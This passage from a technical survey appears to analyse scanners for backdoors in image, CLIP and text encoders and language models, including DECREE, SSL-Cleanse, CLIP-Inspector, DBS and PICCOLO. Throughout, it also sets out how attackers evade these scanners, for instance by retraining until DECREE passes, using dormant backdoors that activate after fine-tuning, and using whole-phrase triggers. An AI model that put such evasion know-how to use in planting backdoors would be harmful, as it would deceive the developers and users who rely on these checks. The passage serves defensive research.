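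Within a year, Tao and colleagues developed DRUPE, an attack that evaded DECREE with a far smaller loss of success than the earlier evasion. In the closest comparison, which uses the same pretraining data, architecture and downstream task as the table above, DRUPE had an attack success rate of 96.72%, compared with 99.13% for ordinary BadEncoder, a loss of about two and a half points instead of thirty. Over nine combinations of pretraining data and task, DRUPE averaged 97.65% and BadEncoder 99.01%, and DRUPE's clean accuracy was less than a point lower.

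DRUPE is a more relevant test of DECREE than the whole-image attacks because it uses the same visible patches as BadEncoder. Its trigger is a static patch, as DECREE assumes, but the attack still evades detection. DECREE also assumes that a successful backdoor must map nearly all triggered images to the same place in embedding space, and this assumption fails for DRUPE. Other scanners struggle with DRUPE as well. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reproduced the attack from the official code and scanned the downstream classifiers with a method called MMBD. Detection accuracy was 4%, and an improved version of MMBD raised it to 60%.

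*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* introduced INACTIVE, an attack that uses an almost invisible change to the image. The attack evaded DECREE in all six settings tested.

| Pretraining data | Downstream task | $\mathcal{PL}^1$ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.25 | 99.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.39 | 98.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 0.15 | 98.73% |
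| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 99.58% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 0.34 | 99.76% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 0.20 | 97.97% |

The INACTIVE encoders show no sign of the trade-off that Feng and colleagues measured. Their attack success rate averages 99.09% and does not fall as the score rises. Their accuracy on clean images averages 73.10%, against 72.96% for clean encoders. Raising the cutoff would not help much. The three clean CIFAR-10 encoders that Feng and colleagues display scored between 0.118 and 0.191, so any cutoff high enough to catch even the lowest-scoring INACTIVE encoder would also flag some clean ones.

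Two more recent attacks had similar results. *DSBA* (2026) reports scores above 0.1 for all its backdoored encoders. BadVision, the attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, scored 0.220 on a CLIP encoder and 0.498 on an EVA encoder, both close to the clean encoders' scores. The EVA result shows the risk of using one cutoff for every encoder. If a clean EVA encoder needs a pattern covering about half the image, a score of 0.2 on another EVA checkpoint should be suspicious, yet DECREE would pass it.

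In the BadVision experiments, DECREE did flag all the CLIP and EVA encoders that the researchers backdoored with BadEncoder, so it can catch this older attack on models that Feng and colleagues did not train. However, the vision-language model that the researchers built on the BadEncoder version performed badly even on clean images, so its users might have noticed a problem without a scan. *DeDe* (2024), which proposes a detector for triggered inputs, reports a separate test in which DECREE flagged some of the attacked encoders and missed others.

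Most of these failures come from papers that introduce an attack. Researchers who design a stealthy attack will normally publish it only if it evades the known defences, so the results are weak evidence of how often DECREE would miss a backdoor in practice. Feng and colleagues' 99.1% is biased the other way because they kept only very effective attacks. The later work does show that an attacker can deliberately evade DECREE and keep a success rate above 95%.

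### A backdoor that wakes up after fine-tuning

Poison-then-Hide, an attack that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2026, poses a different problem because the encoder's backdoor is dormant when the attacker releases it. The backdoor becomes active when a victim fine-tunes the whole model on clean data for a task that the attacker anticipated. Jin and colleagues backdoored a public ResNet50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it as a victim would to classify satellite and aerial scenes. The attack success rate rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87% afterwards.

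They scanned both versions with their own implementation of DECREE, along with clean encoders for comparison.

| Encoders | Flagged by DECREE | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Dormant backdoor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Activated backdoor | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Neural Cleanse's one correct detection was partly luck, because the attacker's target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

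The dormant encoders are a hard case for any scan that looks for backdoor behaviour, because before fine-tuning the trigger almost never produces the attacker's class. The trigger could still move the embeddings in some unusual way, but DECREE would flag the encoder only if a small pattern made them nearly identical. A defender who relies on DECREE would therefore have to scan again after fine-tuning, when the backdoor works.

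DECREE also missed the activated encoders in that second scan, and the trigger's form is an obvious possible cause. The trigger is the same for every image, as DECREE assumes, but it covers the whole image and changes each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3%. Feng and colleagues never claimed to detect such triggers, so these five misses do not contradict their results.

The form of the trigger may not be the full explanation, though. DECREE's mask can take fractional values, so it can express a faint pattern over the whole image. Replacing a fraction $m$ of a pixel with value $x$ by a colour $\Delta$ shifts it by

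$$m(\Delta-x)$$

For a mid-grey pixel ($x=0.5$) and a pattern colour of 1, a shift of 8/255 needs $m=16/255$, or about 0.063. A uniform mask with this value has a $\mathcal{PL}^1$ of 0.063, which is below the cutoff. The mask only approximates the real trigger, because its shift depends on the pixel's value and the real trigger's does not. Still, the cutoff on mask size alone does not prevent DECREE from detecting faint whole-image triggers.

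Two other explanations remain. The search may fail to find the faint pattern because it starts from a random mask and shrinks it, which may make a concentrated patch easier to reach. Or the real trigger may not collapse the embeddings to an average similarity of 0.99. A classifier can assign 87% of triggered images to one class even if their embeddings are fairly spread out, as DRUPE shows. Stamping the true trigger on a few hundred images and computing the average similarity of their embeddings would distinguish these explanations. A result above 0.99 would mean the search missed a trigger that meets the criterion, while a result well below 0.99 would mean the real trigger doesn't meet it.

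The reimplementation may also not work as well as the original. It measures the replaced area, which avoids the mask error in DECREE's printed equations, and it uses the same two thresholds. But it adds a penalty on ragged masks and enforces the similarity requirement through a penalty of fixed weight. It was tested only on clean encoders and this one attack, and it flagged none of the 20 encoders, so the results would be the same if it could not flag anything. Running the same code on a few BadEncoder encoders, which the original flags easily, would test whether it can detect a backdoor.

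The sample is small, too. If DECREE's true detection rate on activated encoders were $p$, the chance of missing all five would be $(1-p)^5$. This chance stays above 5% as long as

$$p<1-0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.45$$

Zero flags among five backdoored encoders are compatible with a detection rate of up to about 45%. They rule out a rate near the 99% of the original evaluation, at which the chance of five misses would be one in ten billion. Counting the dormant and activated encoders together as ten misses would be unsound, because they represent the same attack before and after fine-tuning. Zero flags among ten clean encoders are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

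Trigger inversion can work on this attack in at least one architecture, since CLIP-Inspector, a scanner specialised for CLIP, flagged all five CLIP models that Jin and colleagues tried. This result is not directly comparable with DECREE's failures, which were on ResNet50 encoders.

### What a flag or a pass means

A defender who scans a checkpoint wants to know how likely it is to be backdoored, given the result. The detection rate does not answer this by itself. The answer also depends on how common backdoors are among the checkpoints being scanned. If a share $\pi$ of them are backdoored, the scanner flags a share $d$ of these, and it also flags a share $a$ of the clean ones, then the share of flags that are correct is

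$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}$$

Feng and colleagues' evaluation gives $d=99.1\%$ and $a=1.8\%$. The table applies these rates to 100,000 checkpoints.

| | 1 in 1,000 backdoored | 1 in 10 backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored checkpoints | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 99 | 9,910 |
| Clean checkpoints | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| False alarms | 1,798 | 1,620 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 5% | about 86% |

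The scanner performs equally well in both columns. In the first, clean checkpoints are so numerous that even a low false-alarm rate yields 18 false alarms for every real backdoor. This column more closely resembles a site that scans every upload, if backdoors there are rare. The second fits a defender who already has reason to suspect a checkpoint, for example because an unknown uploader is imitating a popular model. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored checkpoints in either situation.

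The 5% is uncertain because it rests on only two false alarms among 111 clean encoders, a result compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate between about 0.2% and 6.4%. If 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is backdoored, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from under 2% to about 30%. Scanning the same checkpoint again would help little if some peculiarity of the encoder causes the false alarm, since the peculiarity would still be there. When backdoors are rare, a flag is a reason to investigate further, and throwing away every flagged checkpoint would mostly discard clean ones.

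A pass looks much more reliable on the same figures. If 1 checkpoint in 10 is backdoored, passing the scan reduces the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 0.1%. But this assumes that DECREE would catch 99.1% of the backdoors actually in use. If half of them used an attack that it never flags, a pass would reduce the probability only to about 5.4%. If all of them did, the probability would stay at roughly 10%.

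Attackers can influence which of these cases applies, because DECREE's code is public and scanning a small encoder takes seconds. An attacker can run DECREE on a backdoored checkpoint before release and resume training if the score is below 0.1.

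## Other substitutes for the missing label

When scanning a classifier, trigger inversion searches for a trigger that makes the model assign stamped images to a target label. DECREE uses no target and searches only for a trigger that makes the images' embeddings similar to one another, so attackers can evade it by scattering the triggered embeddings. Other scanners replace the label with another target, such as a cluster of unlabelled images, a piece of text, or the class names that a CLIP classifier already uses. This makes the search more specific, but it can miss a backdoor with a different target.

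### Clusters as stand-in classes

An encoder trained on unlabelled photographs still tends to group similar photographs together. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) treats these groups as classes and runs a search much like Neural Cleanse on them. The method is meant for data-poisoning attacks in which the attacker stamps the trigger on a small share of the photographs from one class, such as airplanes. SSLBackdoor and CTRL, the two attacks that DECREE missed in Feng and colleagues' tests, both work this way. Because the trigger appears only on photographs of the target class, training does not directly force stamped photographs of a dog and a ship to have the same embedding.

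The scan has five steps.

1. The defender computes embeddings for a sample of unlabelled images. Zheng and colleagues mostly used a sample 10% of the size of the pretraining set.
2. They choose the number of clusters, $K$, using the silhouette score described below, and run K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into $K$ groups around $K$ centres.
3. For each cluster $i$, they search for a small mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ that move images from other clusters into it. Each round draws one image $x_i$ from the cluster and one image $x_j$ from outside, stamps the second to get $x'_j$, and lowers
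$$-\cos\big(E(x_i),E(x'_j)\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$
4. They run a second search per cluster that penalises $\|m\cdot\Delta\|_1$ instead of the mask's size, so that it can find a faint pattern spread over the whole image.
5. They apply Neural Cleanse's outlier test to the $K$ sizes and the $K$ magnitudes. If any cluster's pattern is much smaller than the others on either measure, with an anomaly index above 2, they flag the encoder.

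The first search in effect moves the embeddings of stamped images toward the middle of the cluster. Scale all embeddings to length 1, and let $\mu$ be the average of the cluster's embeddings and $v$ the embedding of a stamped image. The average cosine between $v$ and the cluster's members is $\mu\cdot v$, which is largest when $v$ points along $\mu$. A pattern that succeeds fully therefore collapses the stamped images, as in DECREE, but at a place the defender chose beforehand. The defender gets $K$ numbers from one encoder and can compare them with each other, so no cutoff taken from other encoders is needed.

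The number of clusters matters a great deal. For a single image, the silhouette score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The defender averages this over all images for each candidate $K$, plots the averages, and looks for the knee, the point on the curve furthest from a straight line between its two ends. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, this procedure chose 20 clusters. The scan then classified only about half of the encoders correctly, which is what a coin toss would achieve when half of them are clean. Averaging each score with its neighbours before looking for the knee gave 100 clusters and an accuracy of 80%. With 20 clusters, several classes presumably share each one, and the trigger leads to a corner of a cluster while the search aims at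 its middle. Zheng and colleagues showed that the smoothing works on the dataset where the plain method had failed, which is weak evidence that it would choose well on another.

If the defender implements the penalty in step 4 as printed, it counts $m\cdot\Delta$, although stamping changes a pixel by $m(\Delta-x)$. Painting pixels black ($\Delta=0$) therefore adds nothing to the penalty, however bright they were. An all-black image has a magnitude of zero, so a cluster of dark pictures could wrongly look suspicious.

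### What the clusters catch

Zheng and colleagues scanned 1,200 ResNet18 encoders, half of them clean. Each row below combines three training methods.

| Pretraining data | Attack | Attack success rate | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSLBackdoor | 38–48% | 99 of 150 | 14 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 60–82% | 112 of 150 | 14 of 150 |
| ImageNet-100 | SSLBackdoor | 32–35% | 108 of 150 | 22 of 150 |
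| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 36–45% | 131 of 150 | 24 of 150 |

The scanner detected 450 of 600 backdoored encoders (75%) and wrongly flagged 74 of 600 clean ones (12.3%). On ImageNet-100, it detected 79.7% of backdoored encoders. The paper's headline figure of 82.2% for that dataset is the share of all encoders, clean and backdoored, that the scanner classified correctly.

These backdoors are much weaker than the ones in DECREE's evaluation, so detecting 75% of them is respectable. Zheng and colleagues report around 50% accuracy for DECREE on the same two attacks. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1 checkpoint in 10 is backdoored, only about 40% of SSL-Cleanse's flags would be correct, compared with about 86% for DECREE at its original error rates. If 1 in 1,000 is backdoored, SSL-Cleanse's figure falls to 0.6%. Testing many clusters on two measures gives a clean encoder many chances to produce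 an outlier, which may be why false alarms were more common with ImageNet-100's hundred clusters (15.3%) than on CIFAR-10 (9.3%).

SSL-Cleanse also needs more images than DECREE. In one test with CTRL on CIFAR-10, SSL-Cleanse caught 38 of 50 backdoored encoders using 10% of the training set, but only 28 using 5%, or 2,500 images. DECREE recovered small patterns from BadEncoder's encoders with as few as 50 images.

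### When the target lies in no cluster

All of these attacks targeted a class in the pretraining data, and the defender's sample came from the same dataset, so the images to be clustered always included the target class. An attacker who controls the training can choose a target class outside that dataset. Feng and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 encoder with a house-number digit as the target, and CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. A defender who clustered CIFAR-10 images would get no cluster of digits. The trigger would send stamped images to a region that none of the $K$ searches aims at. Unless that region happened to lie close to one cluster's centre, the patterns would probably be similar in size and the encoder would pass.

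Zheng and colleagues did not test this case, but they ran a related experiment with labels. They used SSLBackdoor to plant an airplane backdoor in a CIFAR-10 encoder, trained classifiers on it, and scanned those with Neural Cleanse. The anomaly index was 2.05 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, just above the cutoff of 2, and 1.68 for a traffic-sign classifier, which has no airplane class. These results fit the worry about missing targets. However, the index was only 1.42 for an STL-10 classifier, which does have an airplane class, so Neural Cleanse can miss the backdoor even when the target class is present.

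The defender could add more varied images, and one of the new clusters might cover the target, but they can't know which images to add. DECREE doesn't have this problem because it accepts a collapse anywhere in the embedding space. The two scanners therefore miss different attacks, and running both would catch more but also raise more false alarms.

### Text as the target

An attacker can choose any caption as the target in a CLIP-style model, so the defender has no list of targets to check. *SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) searches for the malicious target text and the image trigger at the same time, in the embedding space that images and texts share. It needs neither the training data nor a downstream task.

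The idea can be sketched in the notation used for DECREE. If $t$ is the embedding of the target text and $x'_1,\dots,x'_N$ are the stamped images, the search wants a small pattern and a text for which

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),t\big)$$

is high. Suppose for a moment that $t$ could be any vector at all. For a given pattern, the best choice of $t$ would point along the average of the stamped images' embeddings (scaled to length 1), and the expression above would equal $\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is DECREE's average pairwise similarity. With an unrestricted target, then, searching for a destination and searching for a collapse come to the same thing.

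Tying the search to text restricts where the images may gather. A clean encoder might have places in its embedding space where a fairly small pattern can bring images together but no sentence has an embedding, and a search tied to text could ignore them. The defender could also learn something about what the attacker wanted from a recovered text, whereas DECREE gives a pattern but no target. The search could miss a target that no sentence describes well, such as an abstract or meaningless image. It should work for an ordinary photograph of a truck, since CLIP places it near "a photo of a truck". An encoder trained only on images has no text embeddings to search.

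Zhu and colleagues report a detection rate of over 92% across various settings. In its own evaluation, DECREE flagged 33 of 36 CLIP encoders with caption targets (also about 92%). The two evaluations used different sets of models, so these rates don't show whether looking for the text or looking for a collapse finds more backdoors.

### Triggers split between an image and a question

A model that takes both an image and a text can also have a two-part trigger. In a dual-key backdoor, the attacker trains a visual question-answering model to give a chosen answer only when the picture contains a small patch and the question contains a particular word. A search that only stamps patterns on images will not activate this backdoor, however good it is.

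*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) searches for both parts together. It goes through every answer the model can give and, for each one, optimises a word and a visual trigger until the model gives that answer, so it is not label-free. These models first run an object detector, which picks out regions of the picture and describes each with a vector of features, and the rest of the model receives only those vectors. *TIJO*'s new step is to skip the detector and optimise a vector that it adds directly to the region features. A search over pixels can fail because the detector may not select the region with the patch, or its features may retain so little of the patch that the gradient vanishes.

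For dual-key backdoors, the joint search separated backdoored models from clean ones with an AUC of 0.92. Searching only the image side gave 0.67, and searching only the question gave 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The joint search added the vector to all 36 regions, and adding it to the top-ranked region alone lowered the AUC to 0.72.

Searching among features gives the optimiser a lot of freedom, and Sur and colleagues found that feature triggers could switch the answers of clean models too. In the joint search, the recovered trigger's success rate was therefore nearly useless for detection, with an AUC of 0.53. The AUC of 0.92 came from using the lowest loss the search reached, although a few clean models also reached a loss close to zero. TIJO makes the final decision with a small classifier trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, and a defender with a single suspect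 encoder rarely has such a collection.

### Class names and unrelated images

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sends its labelled data to an outside service and gets back a CLIP classifier. The service adapts CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network. For each image, this network produces a few vectors that go in front of every class name before the text encoder embeds it. A malicious service can put the backdoor in the extra network. The trigger barely moves the image's embedding, but it changes the extra vectors so much that the target class's text becomes the best match. A collapse search on the image encoder would find nothing, because that encoder is clean.

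The scanner therefore works on the whole classifier. Write $\ell_k(x)$ for the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the text embedding of class $k$, including the extra vectors for that image. For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\ell_k(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}$$

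where $D$ is a set of unlabelled images. The expression in brackets is the margin by which class $c$ beats its closest rival. The constraint lets $\delta$ cover the whole image but allows it to change each colour value by at most about 1.6%, which makes it almost invisible. DECREE and Neural Cleanse penalise the size of the mask instead.

The images in $D$ are out-of-distribution, meaning they show none of the candidate classes. Backdoors of this kind also work on unrelated images, so the defender needs no data from the company. Jindal and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from the public Open Images collection. One pass over them, in 32 steps, was enough for each class. The recovered triggers worked 5 to 10% less well with 500 images and 50 to 60% less well with 100.

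For each class, CLIP-Inspector measures the share of held-out images that the recovered $\delta$ sends to the class and the average loss during the search, which is low if the margin was easy to create. It standardises both across the classes, subtracts the loss from the share, and standardises the result again. It flags the model if any class scores 2 or more.

The effect of a fixed cutoff of 2 depends on the number of classes. None of $n$ standardised scores can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, so the rule can never flag a model with four classes or fewer, however obvious the backdoor. With many classes, the risk is a false alarm. If a clean model's scores followed a normal distribution, the largest of 50 would exceed 2 about two-thirds of the time. The clean models in the paper produced far fewer false alarms than that, so their scores must have been more tightly bunched, but this may not hold for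 other tasks. Jindal and colleagues recommend using a few known clean and backdoored models to set the cutoff where possible.

In a test on ten image datasets, with one clean and four backdoored models for each, the scanner caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of the 10 clean ones, for an AUC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same models, had an AUC of 0.495, and Pixel Backdoor, a newer label-based scanner, had 0.687. The scanner's three errors came from datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where CLIP's own accuracy was only 31% to 46% on classes outside the tuning data. One false alarm among ten clean models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

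Jindal and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. The attacker trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered copies, so that getting close to the trigger doesn't help the search. The scanner still detected the backdoors reliably, and this training lowered the attacker's average success rate from 98% to 64%.

CLIP-Inspector needs no image labels, but it was designed for prompt-tuned classes and cannot start without a list of class names, so it is not label-free in the sense that DECREE is. In every test, the list of up to 50 candidates included the attacker's target. That is a fair assumption for a finished classifier, since the company knows its own classes. For a bare CLIP encoder that anyone might use with any caption, the defender would again have to guess the candidates. Jindal and colleagues also detected backdoors in CLIP's image encoder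 after fully fine-tuning the model on images with a visible pattern blended in, but they again searched class by class.

### The test on Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to fully fine-tuned CLIP models and tested it on five that contained their Poison-then-Hide backdoor. The victim had fine-tuned these models to recognise 45 kinds of satellite and aerial scene. CLIP-Inspector flagged all five. Jin and colleagues then used the recovered trigger to repair the model by fine-tuning it on images that carry the trigger but have their correct labels. This reduced the success rate of the attacker's real trigger from about 60% to 2.15% and left accuracy on clean images practically unchanged at 95.07%.

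A rate of 2.15% means the backdoor was essentially gone, because with 45 equally sized classes, 2.2% of the images belong to the target class anyway. The repair also suggests that the search found something related to the real trigger, and it is better evidence of this than the five flags. Jin and colleagues report no results on clean CLIP models for this scanner, and a scanner that flagged every model would also have scored five out of five. That score is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%. A repair with a random faint pattern would have been a useful comparison, because extra fine-tuning on correct labels may weaken a backdoor by itself.

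It's unclear how much the class names contributed to CLIP-Inspector's success where DECREE failed, because Jin and colleagues ran the two scanners on different architectures. CLIP-Inspector also had an advantage because it searched directly for a faint whole-image trigger like the attacker's.

### The methods compared

All five methods require access to the model's weights. The table lists what else they need.

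| Method | What the defender needs | What it searches for | Attacks it suits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Unlabelled images, and a cutoff that suits the type of encoder | A small pattern that collapses the embeddings anywhere | Fixed patches that send all images to nearly the same place | 15–20 seconds for a CIFAR-10 encoder |
| SSL-Cleanse | A larger unlabelled sample that includes the attacker's target class | A small or faint pattern towards each cluster | Poisoned training data, with patches or whole-image triggers | About 20 minutes for an ImageNet-100 encoder, and many false alarms |
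| SEER | An image encoder and a text encoder with a shared space | A target text and an image trigger together | Backdoors in image-text models whose target is a text | A joint search over two unknowns |
| TIJO | A list of possible answers, some clean examples, and known clean and backdoored models | A word and a feature vector for each answer | Triggers split between image and question | One search per answer, plus the collection of known models |
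| CLIP-Inspector | Class names and about 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled images | A faint whole-image change for each class | Backdoors in CLIP classifiers, including those outside the encoders | Under an hour for 50 classes on one A100 graphics processor |

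## Searching for triggers made of words

DECREE can improve an image pattern in many small steps because changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 still gives a valid colour. Text has nothing halfway between one word and another, which is why, according to Feng and colleagues, DECREE does not handle text triggers. A defender can search among vectors that aren't words and convert the result into words afterwards, or search among real words and give up the small steps.

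### Where the gradient stops

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a widely used text encoder, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one can take several. For example, "immensity" becomes "im", "men" and "sity". The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called a word embedding, for each vocabulary entry. In BERT, each of these vectors is 768 numbers long. The encoder produces its embedding of the whole text only at the end.

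Everything after the embedding table is continuous, so a defender can compute how to change a word embedding to make the model misbehave. But the lookup itself has no useful gradient, because neighbouring entries in the table may be unrelated words. The 30,522 word embeddings are also very sparse in 768 dimensions, so a small step away from one usually gives a vector that matches no word.

Trigger size is also a problem. DECREE can start with a large mask and shrink it by fractions of a pixel, but a text trigger has a whole number of tokens. Liu, Shen and colleagues point out in *PICCOLO*, a scanner for text classifiers, that starting with a long text and shortening it would not work either. Given enough words, an optimiser can easily find a sequence that pushes every review towards "positive", even on a clean model.

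### Soft triggers

The simplest way to avoid the limits of the embedding table is to use a soft trigger, a trainable vector that is placed among the word embeddings but need not correspond to any real word.

1. The defender inserts the same vector, or several, into the word embeddings of each sample text.
2. They run the model and compute a loss. For a classifier, this is the error with respect to a suspected target class.
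3. They adjust the inserted vectors by gradient descent and leave everything else fixed.
4. When the loss is low, they look for the real word whose embedding is closest to each vector, and test those words.

The last step can lose most of the effect. Liu and colleagues ran this search on a classifier whose trigger was "immensity". The soft trigger changed the labels of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed the labels of only 25%.

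A soft trigger that works is weak evidence of a backdoor, even if nobody converts it into words. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) let the search use any mixture of word embeddings, and it reached an extremely small loss on a clean classifier as well as on a backdoored one. They explain that a model learns only from the word embeddings in its table, so its behaviour between them is largely undefined.

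### Sharpening a distribution over the vocabulary

Shen and colleagues' own method, DBS, also searches among mixtures but gradually forces them towards a single token. Each trigger position has one adjustable score $w_j$ for every vocabulary entry $j$. With $e_j$ for that entry's word embedding, the model receives the weighted average

$$v=\sum_j \alpha_j e_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\tau)}$$

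The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and sum to 1. If one weight is 1, $v$ is the embedding of a real token.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. Suppose one of BERT's tokens scores 10 points above the others, which all have the same score. At $\tau=2$ it gets only 0.5% of the weight, because there are 30,521 other tokens. At $\tau=1$ it gets 42%, and at $\tau=0.5$ it gets 99.99%.

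Starting at a low temperature doesn't work well, because the loss then has many steep peaks and the search gets stuck on tokens that have little effect. DBS therefore starts high and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, it halves $\tau$ and continues from the same scores. If not, it multiplies $\tau$ by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores to help the search get unstuck. It accepts a result only when a single token has all the weight at each position and the loss is still small.

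This rule avoids the rounding problem because the accepted trigger already consists of real tokens. The search may still end without an acceptable result, or find tokens other than the attacker's. DBS raised more false alarms when the temperature schedule had no cooling, and missed more backdoors when it had no return to higher temperatures.

PICCOLO uses a distribution over whole words rather than tokens. Liu and colleagues adopted this approach after GBDA, a token-level search, failed on the model whose trigger was "immensity". Given three positions, GBDA favoured the tokens "im", "van" and "duty", which form no word and changed the labels of only 70% of the sentences. It optimised each position independently, so nothing kept the pieces of a word together. PICCOLO uses a list of about 7,000 common words and a matrix that converts each word into its tokens. Raising the weight of "immensity"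 therefore raises the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" together, and the search found the trigger.

For longer triggers, PICCOLO takes the 10 or 20 most likely words from each of two trained positions and tests them singly and in pairs, without trying to recover the exact phrase. It flags the model if any word or pair changes more than 90% of the labels. Otherwise, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the words. For each word, it trains a linear classifier to tell from the model's internal representation of a sentence whether the word is present. It then measures how closely the classifier's weights match the features that matter most for the suspected target label.

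In one model, the attacker's trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it had a high attack success rate. The combination "discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the recovered distribution. The sensitivity test still detected the backdoor because "belief" scored 193, above the cutoff of 170. The highest score on a clean comparison model was 119.

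PICCOLO therefore does not try to recover the attacker's exact wording, and the words it returns often do not activate the backdoor by themselves. They are still enough to detect backdoored models fairly reliably. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US programme that includes competitions for backdoor scanners, states that PICCOLO was evaluated on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. On the test models from the sixth round, PICCOLO flagged 213 of 240 backdoored classifiers and 18 of 240 clean ones.

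However, PICCOLO detects fewer backdoored models when the triggers are missing from its word list. When Liu and colleagues used triggers from outside the 7,000 words, it detected 58% of the backdoored models. With a list of 14,000 words that included the triggers, it detected 83%.

### Swapping one real word for another

Gradient-guided swapping only uses replacements from the vocabulary. HotFlip is an early example, and universal adversarial triggers (UAT) extend the idea to one phrase that must work on many texts. Both use the gradient to estimate the effect of a swap without running the model on every possible replacement.

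Suppose the trigger currently contains token $i$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to its word embedding, averaged over the sample texts. Replacing $i$ with token $j$ should change the loss by about

$$(e_j-e_i)\cdot g$$

One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary. The defender either picks the token with the lowest estimate, or runs the model on the best few and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. The defender then repeats this until no swap helps.

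Every intermediate trigger is real text, so nothing is lost in converting the result. The estimate can be inaccurate, however, because a gradient describes the loss only very close to $e_i$, while $e_j$ may be far away and the loss can rise and fall several times in between. Shen and colleagues found that UAT's loss fluctuated for this reason and that the search settled on poor triggers.

DBS had higher detection accuracy than UAT on all three sets of TrojAI test models. It scored 95.4% on sentiment classifiers, compared with 85.4% for UAT, and 90.5% on question-answering models, compared with 78.3%. On models that label names of people and places, DBS was only slightly better, with 91.6% compared with 89.7%.

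### What it costs to try everything

A defender could also skip the gradient and test every possible trigger. Suppose they build candidates from BERT's full vocabulary and add each one to the same 128 test queries, always in the same position. The last column of the table assumes their hardware can encode 10,000 short texts per second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Encodings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
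| 1 | 30,522 | 3.9 million | 6.5 minutes |
| 2 | 932 million | 119 billion | 138 days |
| 3 | 28 trillion | 3.6 quadrillion | about 11,500 years |

For single tokens, exhaustive search does not take much compute and cannot get stuck in a local optimum, so there is little reason to use a more complex method. But it would miss "immensity", which has three tokens. Searching PICCOLO's 7,000 words instead takes about 900,000 encodings for single words and 6.3 billion for pairs. The search over pairs would take roughly a week at the same speed.

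Longer triggers require a shortcut. In a greedy search, the defender tests every one-token trigger, keeps the best 20, tries adding every token to each of those at every position, and again keeps the best 20. Searching for triggers of up to three tokens this way takes 395 million encodings, about 101 times as many as the single-token scan, or 11 hours at the assumed speed.

The shortcut depends on part of the trigger having part of the effect. If the attacker's phrase does nothing until it is complete, none of its words will stand out in the first round, and the search will probably discard them. The SOS attack trains the model to react only to the whole phrase by adding incomplete versions of the trigger, with their correct labels, to the training data. DBS doesn't build its triggers word by word, but SOS made its search harder too. DBS's accuracy was 87.5% on SOS, compared with 95% and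 100% on two other advanced attacks.

### Recovering known triggers from language models

Recovering the attacker's exact words would help a defender filter incoming texts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tried to recover them with a greedy search on Flan-T5-small, a language model. They fine-tuned ten copies to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in five of them, with "positive" as the target.

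The main difficulty for Li and colleagues was that many ordinary words make a review sound more positive. "Magnificent" does this in any competent model, so it scores well in a search for the trigger even though it is unrelated to the backdoor. They therefore excluded strongly positive or negative words from the search and penalised candidates whose internal representations resembled those of genuinely positive reviews.

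With this penalty, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens in all five backdoored models. The paper shows three-word results for only two of the models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. A plot of the detection scores shows the backdoored models separated from the clean ones, but ten models are too few to estimate error rates reliably.

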